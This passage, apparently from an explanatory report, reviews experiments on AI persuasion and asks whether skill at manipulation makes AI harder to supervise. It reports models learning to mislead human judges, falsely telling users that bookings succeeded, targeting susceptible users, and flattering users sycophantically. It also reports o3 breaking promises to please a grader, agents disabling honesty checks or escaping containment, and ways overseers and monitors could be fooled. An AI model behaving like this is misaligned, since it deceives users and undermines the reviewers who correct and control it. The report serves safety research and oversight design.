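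A second AI searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the version without those instructions. If manipulation worked reliably, the version instructed to manipulate should have changed many more minds.

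| Topic | Compared with the cards | Effect of adding manipulative instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions of the AI changed beliefs more, and led more people to agree to sign a petition | No detectable difference |
| Finance | Both versions changed beliefs more, and led more people to invest their bonus | More people became surer of an existing view, but no more changed sides or invested |
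| Health | The manipulative version led more people to change sides | More people changed sides |

In the policy task, replies with manipulative techniques were more than three times as common, but there was no detectable gain in influence. Some techniques may have backfired, as people were less likely to move in the AI's direction in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt. They were more likely to do so when the AI disparaged other people or cast doubt on the world around them.

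These links between techniques and results may not be causal. An AI might appeal to guilt mainly when someone is already resisting, which would make the appeal look ineffective even if it helped a little. Akbulut and colleagues also did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, so some of the links may be due to chance. They counted techniques only in the policy conversations, so the finance and health results show the effect of the instructions, not of a measured number of attempts. Techniques are also hard to count, and the AI judge agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples but with human raters on only 57% of a harder set.

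Still, the results are a good reason to measure attempts and success separately. A company that counted only manipulative replies could conclude that it had made a model safer even though the model changed just as many minds. If it measured only changed minds, it could miss a model that often tried to persuade people by frightening them but failed.

A result from one setting may also not apply in another. The AI had the most influence in finance and the least in health, where its safety training perhaps made it repetitive. The health cards were also written as user reviews and were unusually persuasive, so the AI had less room to outperform them. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health tasks, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action, even though fewer of them became surer of their views.

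### From opinions to actions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether talking to an AI made people more likely to sign real petitions. They recruited 14,779 British adults and counted people as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and submitted the form. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

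The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Using facts about the issue to argue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for an AI that could combine all the strategies. The AI got signatures mostly from people who already supported the cause, but mostly changed the opinions of people who did not. An AI may therefore be able to get people to act without changing their minds, and an experiment that measures only opinions would not detect this.

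AI can also raise money. In the last experiment with professional persuaders, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21p compared with a neutral chat. Canvassers whose company had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by about 7p.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations (2026)* had a different result. Most of its 572 participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, while the rest acted as advisers. Some of those deciding talked to ChatGPT-5.5 or a human adviser first, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. The results may differ because Claude was instructed to raise as much as it could, while ChatGPT's role was to advise. People may also be more careful with £97 than with £1.

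All of these actions were small and harmless. Researchers can't ethically test whether an AI could talk someone into emptying a savings account or breaking the law, so the worst cases will probably remain untested.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Outside experiments, few people use a chatbot to have their minds changed. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when an everyday assistant has a hidden political goal. They built their own chatbot and gave American voters four weeks to get used to it. They then divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups for eight more weeks and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week.

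For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and at the end one of them had a single conversation in which the AI openly argued about basic income.

Velez and colleagues measured the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much opinions vary between people. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. They estimate that if the issue had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have shifted 21% of votes and the hidden persuasion 1%, which is small enough to be chance. The open conversation worked about as well as in other experiments, so an unpersuasive AI or unusually stubborn participants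 don't explain the weak effect of hidden persuasion.

One reason was that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested questions to create more openings. The effect was small even among people who did see it mentioned. Velez and colleagues estimate that passing remarks in conversations about things like household budgets moved these people by about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the sustained argument in the open conversation.

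People given the hidden persuader also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that AI persuades less when people think it is politically biased, so a company that tried harder to persuade users might lose influence as well as customers.

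A determined company could probably persuade people somewhat more effectively than this. Velez and colleagues told their chatbot to be restrained, gave it no special training in persuasion and concentrated on one issue. Participants also knew they were in a study. But the researchers chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, and paid people to use the chatbot often. The experiment is the best evidence so far on hidden persuasion in ordinary use, and it suggests that the large effects in other studies depend heavily on getting people to have the conversation.

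### How long the effects last

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI conversation with a three-minute video in which a teacher argued for giving undocumented immigrants cheaper college tuition. Each raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later. In a second experiment, the AI was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements.

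This seems to conflict with the finding that AI clearly outperformed debaters and canvassers. The instructions given to the AI may explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues told their AI to listen, show compassion and build rapport, as successful canvassers do. In the large British experiments, a similar canvassing approach did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

Several teams contacted participants again after weeks or months. Velez and colleagues did this for an earlier test, in which they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably.

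| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, on social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), on British policies | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Chen and colleagues, on college tuition | 5 weeks | About 40% |
| Lin and colleagues, on candidates and a ballot measure | More than a month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), AI against experts | 5–10 months | 14% |

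In the last of these, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. The lasting effects on opinion show that participants were not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But to change an election result, an AI would do best to talk to people shortly before they voted.

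### The arithmetic of scale

The average effect on a population is the effect on each person reached multiplied by the share of people reached. If a conversation moves opinion by 10 points and reaches 5% of voters, average opinion moves by 0.05 × 10, or half a point. If that shift carried over fully into votes, it would amount to 500,000 votes in an electorate of 100 million, which could decide a close election. If the effect faded at the rate seen in the British experiments, about 200,000 of those votes would remain after a month.

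Chen and colleagues estimate that a large, month-long YouTube advertising campaign might reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes, a gain of 0.05 points among those who saw the advertisements. The imaginary chatbot campaign would do ten times as well, but only because it is assumed to reach 5% of voters. When the researchers advertised a chatbot through Meta, Facebook's parent company, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisements (0.9%) wrote it at least two messages.

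| Campaign | Share of people who take in the message | Effect on each of them | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary chatbot campaign | 5% of voters | 10 points | 0.5 points |
| Chatbot advertised on Meta | 0.9% of those who see the advertisement | 5 points after five weeks | 0.04 points |
| YouTube advertisements, lowest expert estimate | Everyone who sees them | 0.05 points | 0.05 points |
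| YouTube advertisements, median expert estimate | Everyone who sees them | 0.7 points | 0.7 points |

The last two rows differ because nobody knows how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey carries over to real life. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts, whose estimates ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. They used the lowest estimate, 1%, for advertisements but assumed that chatbots would keep their full effect, which gives a cost per vote gained of $48–74 for AI conversations and $100 for advertisements. With the median estimate, advertisements would cost only about $7 per vote, so the claim that chatbots are cheaper depends on an assumption that strongly favours them.

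The owner of a popular chatbot already has users, so it would not have to advertise for conversations. But few of those conversations are about elections. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. At that rate, someone who had ten conversations a week would discuss the subject about once every 20 weeks. The owner's total influence could grow if more people turned to AI for political advice, or if the owner steered users' opinions on many issues at once. Steering opinions on many issues would also give outside auditors more chances to detect it.

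### AI companions and people with authority

None of these experiments tested an AI that someone treats as a friend or partner. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the settings they did not study. The debaters, canvassers and AI were all strangers to the participants, but messages from someone we know can be unusually effective.

The eight-week experiment is the closest evidence, but it gives only weak hints. Hidden persuasion had a larger effect on participants who already trusted the chatbot (0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021), but this difference could easily be due to chance. The chatbot was also a general assistant that rarely had a chance to discuss the subject it was meant to persuade people about. People might talk to a companion every day about their money, health and relationships, which would give it many more chances to influence their decisions.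 But the quiz takers who caught Claude giving bad advice became harder to persuade, and a companion's user would have more time to notice bad advice.

The number of people an AI can reach also matters much less when its target can approve a large payment or shut down an AI system. The AI would need to influence only that person, perhaps only once. We can't predict from an average effect of 10 points whether a particular official would give in, because people vary. In the quiz, some people followed Claude's suggestions every time and others only a tenth of the time.

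Of these experiments, the quiz most resembles such a decision, because it had a right answer and money at stake. Claude's misleading advice raised the share of wrong answers from 30% to 45%. But the rules banned quiz takers from searching the web, while an official could check the facts and ask a colleague. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in their comparison with experts that AI systems might influence the people who audit them, but their participants were online volunteers with no responsibility for the AI they were talking to.

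## Does skill at manipulation make an AI harder to supervise?

An AI that is good at changing people's minds might use that skill on the people who check its work. It would not need a plan to do so, because training could teach it the habit. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Most safeguards end in a person's judgement. Someone reads the test results, approves the code or decides to switch the system off.
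2. Training rewards answers that people approve of.
3. An AI can sometimes win approval by misleading people.
4. Training may therefore teach an AI to influence its judges instead of doing the work well.

If this is right, manipulation differs from a skill like translation because it can affect the check as well as the work.

### How much depends on people's judgement?

The first two premises are only partly true. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company decided whether to release a new version of the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI ran automated tests, asked experts to try the model and collected ratings from a small group of users. People then weighed the results and decided.

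Many smaller decisions never reach a person. At Anthropic, for example, software selects the few transcripts that staff read. Skill at influencing people does not directly help an AI against a program that counts failed tests, because the program has no opinion to change.

Developers used to rely mainly on human ratings to train AI models. They trained a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people would like, and used its predictions as the reward. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) report in *Who's in Charge?* that developers now also use examples generated from written principles, but that human feedback is still central. For mathematics and code, developers can often reward correct answers directly.

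An AI is therefore under the most pressure to please people when there is no automatic check on its work, as with advice, research plans and summaries. Supervisors have to rely on this kind of work when they decide what an AI may do next.

### Wrong answers that people accept

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the third premise with human judges. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

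The training rewarded output that looked right, whether or not it was right. For the passages, it rewarded answers that a preference model predicted people would like. For the programs, it rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people who check code usually try only a few simple cases.

Wen and colleagues then paid 45 people to judge answers from before and after this training, without telling them which was which. The judges had three minutes for each passage question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct decisions. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers after training, depending on the set-up, although the answers were hardly more accurate. They also accepted more of the wrong ones:

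| Source of the ratings behind the reward (passage questions) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| People who judged answers to this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Users of a public site that compares chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |

For programs, the share rose by 18.3 points. The models had learned to invent evidence or select it from the passages. Their programs had become harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. A detection method that was almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did no better than chance on these models.

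The judges would probably have caught more errors if they hadn't been rushed, but a reviewer with hundreds of AI-written changes to approve is rushed too.

Ordinary users can also approve of answers that are bad for them. Sharma and colleagues used AI to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a user might form false beliefs or hand over important personal decisions. The most common severe problem, a risk of badly distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind.

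Some users had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, for instance by confronting the supposed conspirators. Most of them still believed the theories, so they had no reason to rate Claude badly. *Who's in Charge?* can't show that the risky content caused the higher ratings, but experimental evidence supports that explanation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who had talked to a sycophantic AI were more certain they were in the right and less inclined to repair a conflict. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

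### An AI that targets susceptible users

The fourth premise requires an AI to learn to influence its judges. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observed this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users.

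In one task, the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error. The user could not see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it. After a few rounds of training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In another task, users described a harmful temptation, such as drug use, and rewarded the model for encouraging them.

Most real users would not reward such encouragement, so the researchers also tried a population in which only 2% of users did. The model learned to recognise these users from information about their characters. It encouraged them and gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

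A tester could easily miss this. If a reviewer reads 50 conversations at random, there is about a 36% chance (0.98^50) that none involves a user from the susceptible 2%. With 200 conversations, the chance falls below 2%. But a tester who makes up sensible, independent users would never see the bad behaviour, however many conversations they tried.

The experiment's main weakness is that it had no real users. Williams and colleagues also designed the ratings to reward harmful behaviour, so the results are a warning that training can produce such behaviour, not an estimate of how often it does.

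Paid raters are harder to target than users, because the AI usually knows nothing about the person rating its answer. It can learn only what works on raters in general. An anonymous reviewer has the same protection, but a supervisor who works with the same AI every day does not if it saves notes about their preferences.

### The GPT-4o update

Something similar happened in a real product in April 2025, though without any sign of targeting. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it because it was too agreeable. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

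The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's review did not stop the release. The model did well in automated tests, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the small group of users who tried it liked it. The company completed the release on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began to restore the old version on Monday.

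Users' approval had therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release the resulting model. A habit that pleased users also made the model look good in the review, whether or not the model was trying to get released.

But OpenAI corrected the mistake within days. The flattery was obvious, and the company could restore the old version. OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice a model that pleased users with subtly wrong answers, as Wen and colleagues' models did.

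### Siding with the grader

During training, software called a grader often scores a model's answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model does what its developers want or what it thinks the grader rewards. These usually coincide, so the researchers gave models false beliefs under which the two differed.

The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run meant to improve its abilities, without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The table gives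 the share of runs in which each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. In a second test, where the model could falsify a report, the gap was also much larger late in training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions were more likely on average to follow the grader's supposed taste in trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leaders instead, the models' choices changed much less over training. This suggests the models had become more sensitive to the grader in particular.

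The late version kept its promise more reliably than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A clear check for honesty might therefore work very well on such a model. The danger arises when nobody checks the model's work for honesty, or when the model believes the grader rewards only results.

Because the grader was software, the experiment doesn't show that o3 would manipulate a person. It shows a model trying to win its judge's approval, while Wen and colleagues show that human judges can approve of the wrong things. The combination is worrying, but neither experiment tested it. Højmark and colleagues also studied only one training run and mostly short programming tasks, without the safety training a finished product would have had. They suspect such training may partly teach a capable model what graders want to see, but did not test this.

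### Why one test is not enough

A developer might hope to measure how manipulative a model is and supervise the worst ones more closely. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, give reason to doubt that a single test could do this. They ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings:

| Setting | What the model could do | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
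| Bargaining | Overstate how much it valued a shared resource | How often it lied |
| Debate | Argue for a false claim | How often the jurors moved its way |
| Village | Hold back tokens from a common fund | The share it kept |
| Sales | Hide a product's faults from a buyer | Misleading and false answers |
| Committee | Favour a candidate it had secret ties to | How much it inflated the rating |
| Inbox | Keep emails on one topic from its user | How much more often it mishandled those emails than others |

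No people took part. The jurors and other participants were AI models, and the buyer followed a script. The researchers varied the model's instructions, from forbidding manipulation to permitting it, as well as the reward on offer and how much the model needed to manipulate to succeed.

For the first five settings, Zaman and colleagues ranked the models by how much they manipulated when they had permission. They then compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. For six models, the formula is

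ρ = 1 − (sum of *d*²)/35,

where *d* is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. The average over the ten pairs of settings was 0.055. Four pairs had negative correlations, including Debate and Sales at −0.54, and the most manipulative model in Debate was the least manipulative in Sales.

A company might choose the most honest of the six models in a sales test and use it to negotiate contracts. If the models' rankings in sales and negotiation are unrelated, the company has a one in six chance of having chosen the most manipulative negotiator, the same as if it had picked a model at random.

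With only six models, the correlation for any one pair is weak evidence. Two unrelated rankings of six models typically give a correlation about 0.45 above or below zero, so the −0.54 could be due to chance. The average correlation is better evidence, because a strong general tendency to manipulate should have made most of the correlations clearly positive.

Debate measures whether the model changed the jurors' minds, which is mainly a capability, while Sales counts misleading answers whether or not they would work on a buyer. This difference may explain part of the disagreement, and it is another reason not to use one score to predict the other.

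The main influence on manipulation also differed between settings. Task difficulty mattered most in Debate, Sales and Committee, the size of the penalty for lying in Bargaining, and the instructions in Village. The researchers later added Inbox to check the pattern, and correctly predicted that instructions would matter most there too. A developer who varied only the instructions would miss the main influence in four of the six settings.

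Inbox is the closest of the six to supervision, because the AI controls what a person sees. Claude Opus 4.7 hid almost nothing, even when it had permission to. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, mishandled emails on the chosen topic about 20 percentage points more often than other emails, even when told never to let the topic affect its decisions. How well forbidding manipulation works as a safeguard therefore depends on the model. The researchers did not measure whether the models recognised that they were being tested, so they could behave differently in real use.

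### The case that persuasion is an overrated risk

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who now works at Anthropic, thinks people worry too much about AI persuasion. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he says some fields gain more than others from extra intelligence. He thinks a million more scientists would produce much more science, but a million more experts in persuasion would achieve very little.

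Karnofsky's evidence is that political campaigns spend large sums looking for better messages but rarely find one that changes many votes. He accepts that some studies report large effects, but he says they mostly cover subjects people have thought little about. Changing how someone votes or behaves is much harder. OpenAI had by then dropped persuasion from the list of risks it formally tracks.

Later experiments partly support him. Eight weeks of hidden political persuasion had almost no effect. Short conversations did get many people to sign real petitions, but people risk little by signing one. A supervisor who approves an unsafe system could lose their job, so they have a strong reason to be careful.

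Institutions also do not have to depend on one person's judgement. Bengio's committee for testing a new AI is one example. A company can require several people to review any important change separately and let any of them stop it.

Those reviewers can also get help from other AI systems, for example by asking a second AI to look for mistakes when the first claims that a change is safe. Karnofsky similarly hopes that several responsible companies could use their own systems to detect and counter rogue AIs.

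Manipulation might not be the best way for an AI to escape supervision. Karnofsky suggests that an AI that wanted power could do well by being helpful and honest and waiting for people to trust it and put it in charge of more and more. In that case, better manipulation would add little to the danger, because people would give up control without being manipulated.

### Judgements that people have no reason to resist

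The comparison with voters is weakest for technical work. Voters may have supported a party for years, but a reviewer checking a long program usually has no earlier opinion to defend. Misleading the judges in Wen and colleagues' study did not require changing any belief they cared about. They wanted to be right and earned more when they were, but they still accepted most of the wrong answers to questions about a passage.

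Extra reviewers help less here than one might expect. If a company accepted an answer only when three people independently approved it, about 7% of wrong answers would get through at the 41.0% error rate from before training (0.41³). At the 65.1% rate from after training, about 28% would get through.

Real reviewers are not fully independent either. If all three read the same AI-written summary of each change, and 5% of the summaries of bad changes would mislead any reader, at least 5% of bad changes will get through no matter how many reviewers the company adds. Reviewers who look at the original work separately would protect the company much better.

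How a company weighs conflicting opinions of a model also matters. Some of the people who reviewed the GPT-4o update had doubts, but OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval. It has since said it will let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

### A few well-placed people

If one person acting alone can give an AI access to a system or turn off its monitoring, the average person's resistance to manipulation offers little protection. Williams and colleagues' model identified the susceptible 2% of users without affecting anyone else.

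Karnofsky thinks that strangers are hard to persuade, but he makes an exception for people who have a relationship with an AI, because "people do care about their relationships more than they care about their beliefs". He worries about a future in which 1% or 10% of the population has an AI companion and is completely loyal to it. They might help it even if its request were violent or absurd.

Sharma and colleagues found early signs of this kind of attachment. Some users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, and others treated it as a romantic partner. These cases were rare, and the research doesn't show whether any of these users were responsible for supervising an AI. A company could reduce the risk by rotating its reviewers and preventing anyone from removing a safeguard alone.

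### Advisers with the same flaw

A second AI can help a reviewer only if it notices what the reviewer misses. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, and in the booking task it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. But the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which GPT-4o-mini was worse at recognising as harmful.

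An adviser may also have learned to value the wrong things. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes scored an answer higher even though that answer was more likely to distort a user's beliefs or take over their decisions. If an adviser has learned to prioritise what its grader rewards, as the late versions of o3 did, it may give the advice it expects to score well.

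Suppose an adviser catches 90% of misleading answers. A second adviser with unrelated weaknesses would catch 90% of the rest, so only 1% would get through. A second copy of the same model would probably miss most of the same answers, so close to 10% would still get through. Companies could use advisers from different developers, though these may still share weaknesses if their training was similar. Companies would also have to test each adviser on the job it will do, since Zaman and colleagues found that a model's honesty in one setting was a poor guide to its honesty in another.

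The most useful adviser would point to something the reviewer can check, such as a test to run or a passage to read in the original, so the reviewer would not have to decide which of two AI systems sounded more convincing.

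## Can a general-purpose AI be capable without these two abilities?

A company might prefer to build an AI that can't mislead its reviewers or weaken its own safeguards. If both abilities come with general competence, though, no developer could leave them out of a general-purpose AI, and calling them additional concerns may be a mistake.

### Skills that come with other skills

The code that trains a neural network is ordinary code. It loads examples, measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats. A program that learns to forecast electricity demand does much the same. An AI that can write and debug that program can also write and debug the code that trains a neural network.

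Similarly, explaining overlaps with persuading. A tutor explaining that heavy objects don't fall faster has to persuade the student, by finding an example that conflicts with what the student believes and presenting it without causing offence. In the large British experiments, telling a model to use facts and evidence was the most effective way to make it persuasive.

Conitzer tested the programming half of this argument in November 2026. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI to train as large a language model from scratch as it could in its current environment. He gave no real detail about how to proceed, and the AI did the whole job without help. He then asked it to improve the small model, and it tried and evaluated many changes, apparently with some success.

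The small model was still poor, and far less capable than the AI that built it. Conitzer points out that he had little computing power and no access to the companies' best internal models. The test shows that an AI can carry out many of the steps of building another AI, but not that it can invent better methods. The AI also built a separate model rather than changing itself. Still, it seems to have been limited more by a lack of computing power than by a lack of know-how.

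The overlap between general capability and these two abilities is weaker at the highest levels of skill. Claude could write most of Anthropic's code when its suggestions about what to try next were still usually worse than researchers' good decisions. Manipulation also looks easier than persuasion to separate from explaining, since a tutor doesn't need to frighten a student. But this is mostly a difference in what an AI tends to do rather than what it can do, because an AI that can explain to a pensioner why a fraudulent email works has enough knowledge to write one.

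### Leaving knowledge out of training

Developers choose a model's training data, so they could try to filter out the knowledge behind each ability. They might remove research papers on neural networks and examples of training code to prevent self-modification, and sales manuals, propaganda and accounts of confidence tricks to prevent manipulation.

Filtering works best on knowledge that is rare and confined to a few sources, such as how to grow a particular dangerous virus. Self-modification and manipulation rely on knowledge that is common and found in many sources. Training a network requires statistics, algebra and general programming, which a useful coding assistant needs anyway, and a model with web access could look up the rest. Persuasion appears in novels, court speeches and letters to newspapers, and a filter that removed all of it would leave very little human writing.

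A model can also learn to mislead without being trained on text about it. Wen and colleagues' models did so when they were rewarded for answers that looked right, and filtering the original data would not have removed that reward.

The losses would also be considerable. A model with no knowledge of neural networks couldn't help a hospital check its scan-reading software, and one with no knowledge of confidence tricks might fail to warn a user about one. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest keeping an AI's knowledge narrow and specialised as one way to reduce the danger. This could work for a system that only predicts protein shapes, but such a system isn't general-purpose.

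A narrower filter might still help. A company could leave out documents about its monitoring software, the layout of its training systems and the habits of its reviewers. Few customers would need this information, and a model without it would have to find out how its safeguards worked before it could get around them.

### Ability without access

A model may have the skill to retrain a network but lack permission to change its own weights. Another may write very persuasively but send its work only to a proof checker, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows. Persuasion has no effect on the checker. The model might exploit a bug in it, but that would be hacking rather than manipulation of people.

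Developers can withhold access in several ways, and some cost users much more than others.

| What the developer withholds | What this prevents | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to change its weights | Retraining itself directly | Very little, as most products keep the weights fixed during use |
| Permission to edit its scaffold | Changing its own instructions and checks | An agent that improves its own way of working |
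| Memory between sessions | Saving bad lessons, or notes on how to influence someone | Continuity, because the user has to explain each project again |
| Large amounts of computing power | Training a strong successor | Nothing for most users, but a great deal for an AI company |
| Long replies in its own words | Most arguments and emotional appeals | Explanations, drafts and tutoring |
| Any human reader | Persuasion | All work that software can't check |

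Most people could use an AI for years without wanting it to edit its own scaffold, but almost everyone wants to read what it writes. An AI therefore loses less of its usefulness when developers withhold self-modification than when they withhold contact with people.

AI companies are the main exception. An AI assigned to improve its own training code needs the same access that makes self-modification possible. The company can make the AI work on a copy and have someone approve each change before it takes effect, but it can't withhold the access altogether.

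Withholding one kind of access may also leave another route open. An agent that can't access its own weights might rent computers online and retrain a model someone else has published. Containment can also fail. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes incidents in 2026 in which agents escaped containment.

### Systems that only answer questions

An "oracle" is an AI that only answers questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed ways to control one and found considerable challenges even with this narrow approach. An oracle can't edit files or hire anyone, but like an AI in a box, it can still influence whoever reads its answers.

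Shorter answers limit an AI's influence on people. An oracle allowed to say only yes or no can't flatter anyone or tell a moving story. But a single false answer can still do harm if the question is whether a new model is safe to release, and a short answer gives the reader less to check.

The safest questions to ask an oracle are those whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify. If the oracle factors a number, anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors. For other questions, a company could thoroughly check a random sample of the answers. If the company checks 10% of them and the oracle gives 20 false ones, the chance of missing them all is about 12% (0.9^20). If the oracle gives only one false answer, the chance of missing it is 90%. Sampling is therefore likely to expose an oracle that lies often, but it would probably miss a single lie about something important.

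An oracle may also have a reason to manipulate people if it has a goal of its own, even a harmless one. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* summarises Bostrom's worry that an oracle could steer its users towards easy and useless questions. For example, an oracle that wanted a high accuracy score could get one if people asked it only whether the sun would rise tomorrow.

### Tools instead of agents

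Karnofsky once thought that a capable AI need not have a goal of this kind. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of the group now called MIRI, gave Google Maps as an example of what he called a tool. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and it gains nothing by tricking the driver. Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as two short programs:

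| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Calculate which action would score best, given the existing data | Summarise the calculation for the user |
| Agent | Calculate which action would score best, given the existing data | Carry out the action |

If programmers can separate the steps, they can build the tool and leave out the agent. Karnofsky thought this would work for self-improvement too. People could run a tool through an improvement process that stopped after a set number of rounds and produced a better tool.

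A limit on rounds prevents a runaway process, but it doesn't make each round safe. The Darwin Gödel Machine stopped after 80 rounds, and one of its agents still disabled the check on its honesty.

Karnofsky's reason for trusting the summary in step 2 also applies better to Google Maps than to a language model. Programmers decided what Google Maps displays, but a language model learns how to write its summaries, and training for approval can teach it to make a bad plan look good. The two steps are harder to separate in a language model because the same network works out the answer and puts it into words.

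A person who reads the summary might not catch the problem. Conitzer compares this to a judge deciding on bail who sees that an AI has labelled someone "high-risk", and doubts that the judge would ever go against that label. *Tools want to become agents*, a reply to the tool proposal, argues that if a user asks for the best plan that uses the available resources, the AI itself is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let the AI improve itself and act. The user can refuse, but would be turning down the plan the tool rates as best.

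People can also turn a tool into an agent. Bengio argued in his early *FAQ* that this was easy, citing Auto-GPT, a program that gave a language model goals and let it act on them.

### Why agents beat tools

Gwern gives two reasons why people would choose agents even if tools were safer. The first is economic. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, speeding up everything else can't make the firm more than twice as fast. People can also make the results worse. In a form of chess that paired human players with computers, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square.

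Customers also tend to want a finished job rather than instructions for doing it themselves. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares similarly argue in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that AI companies build agents because their users want them and it makes business sense. The spread of coding agents by 2026 bears out this part of Gwern's prediction.

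Gwern's second reason is that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose an AI has to find the temperature, between 0 and 100 degrees, at which a machine part fails. If it gets results from tests at random temperatures, it will need roughly 100 of them to get within about a degree. If it can choose the temperature for each test, it can halve the remaining range every time and will need only seven.

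The same applies to AI training, where an agent can pick the most useful examples, adjust its own training settings and even design a better network. These are forms of self-modification, so if Gwern is right, a developer who rules them out will end up with a slower and less capable AI.

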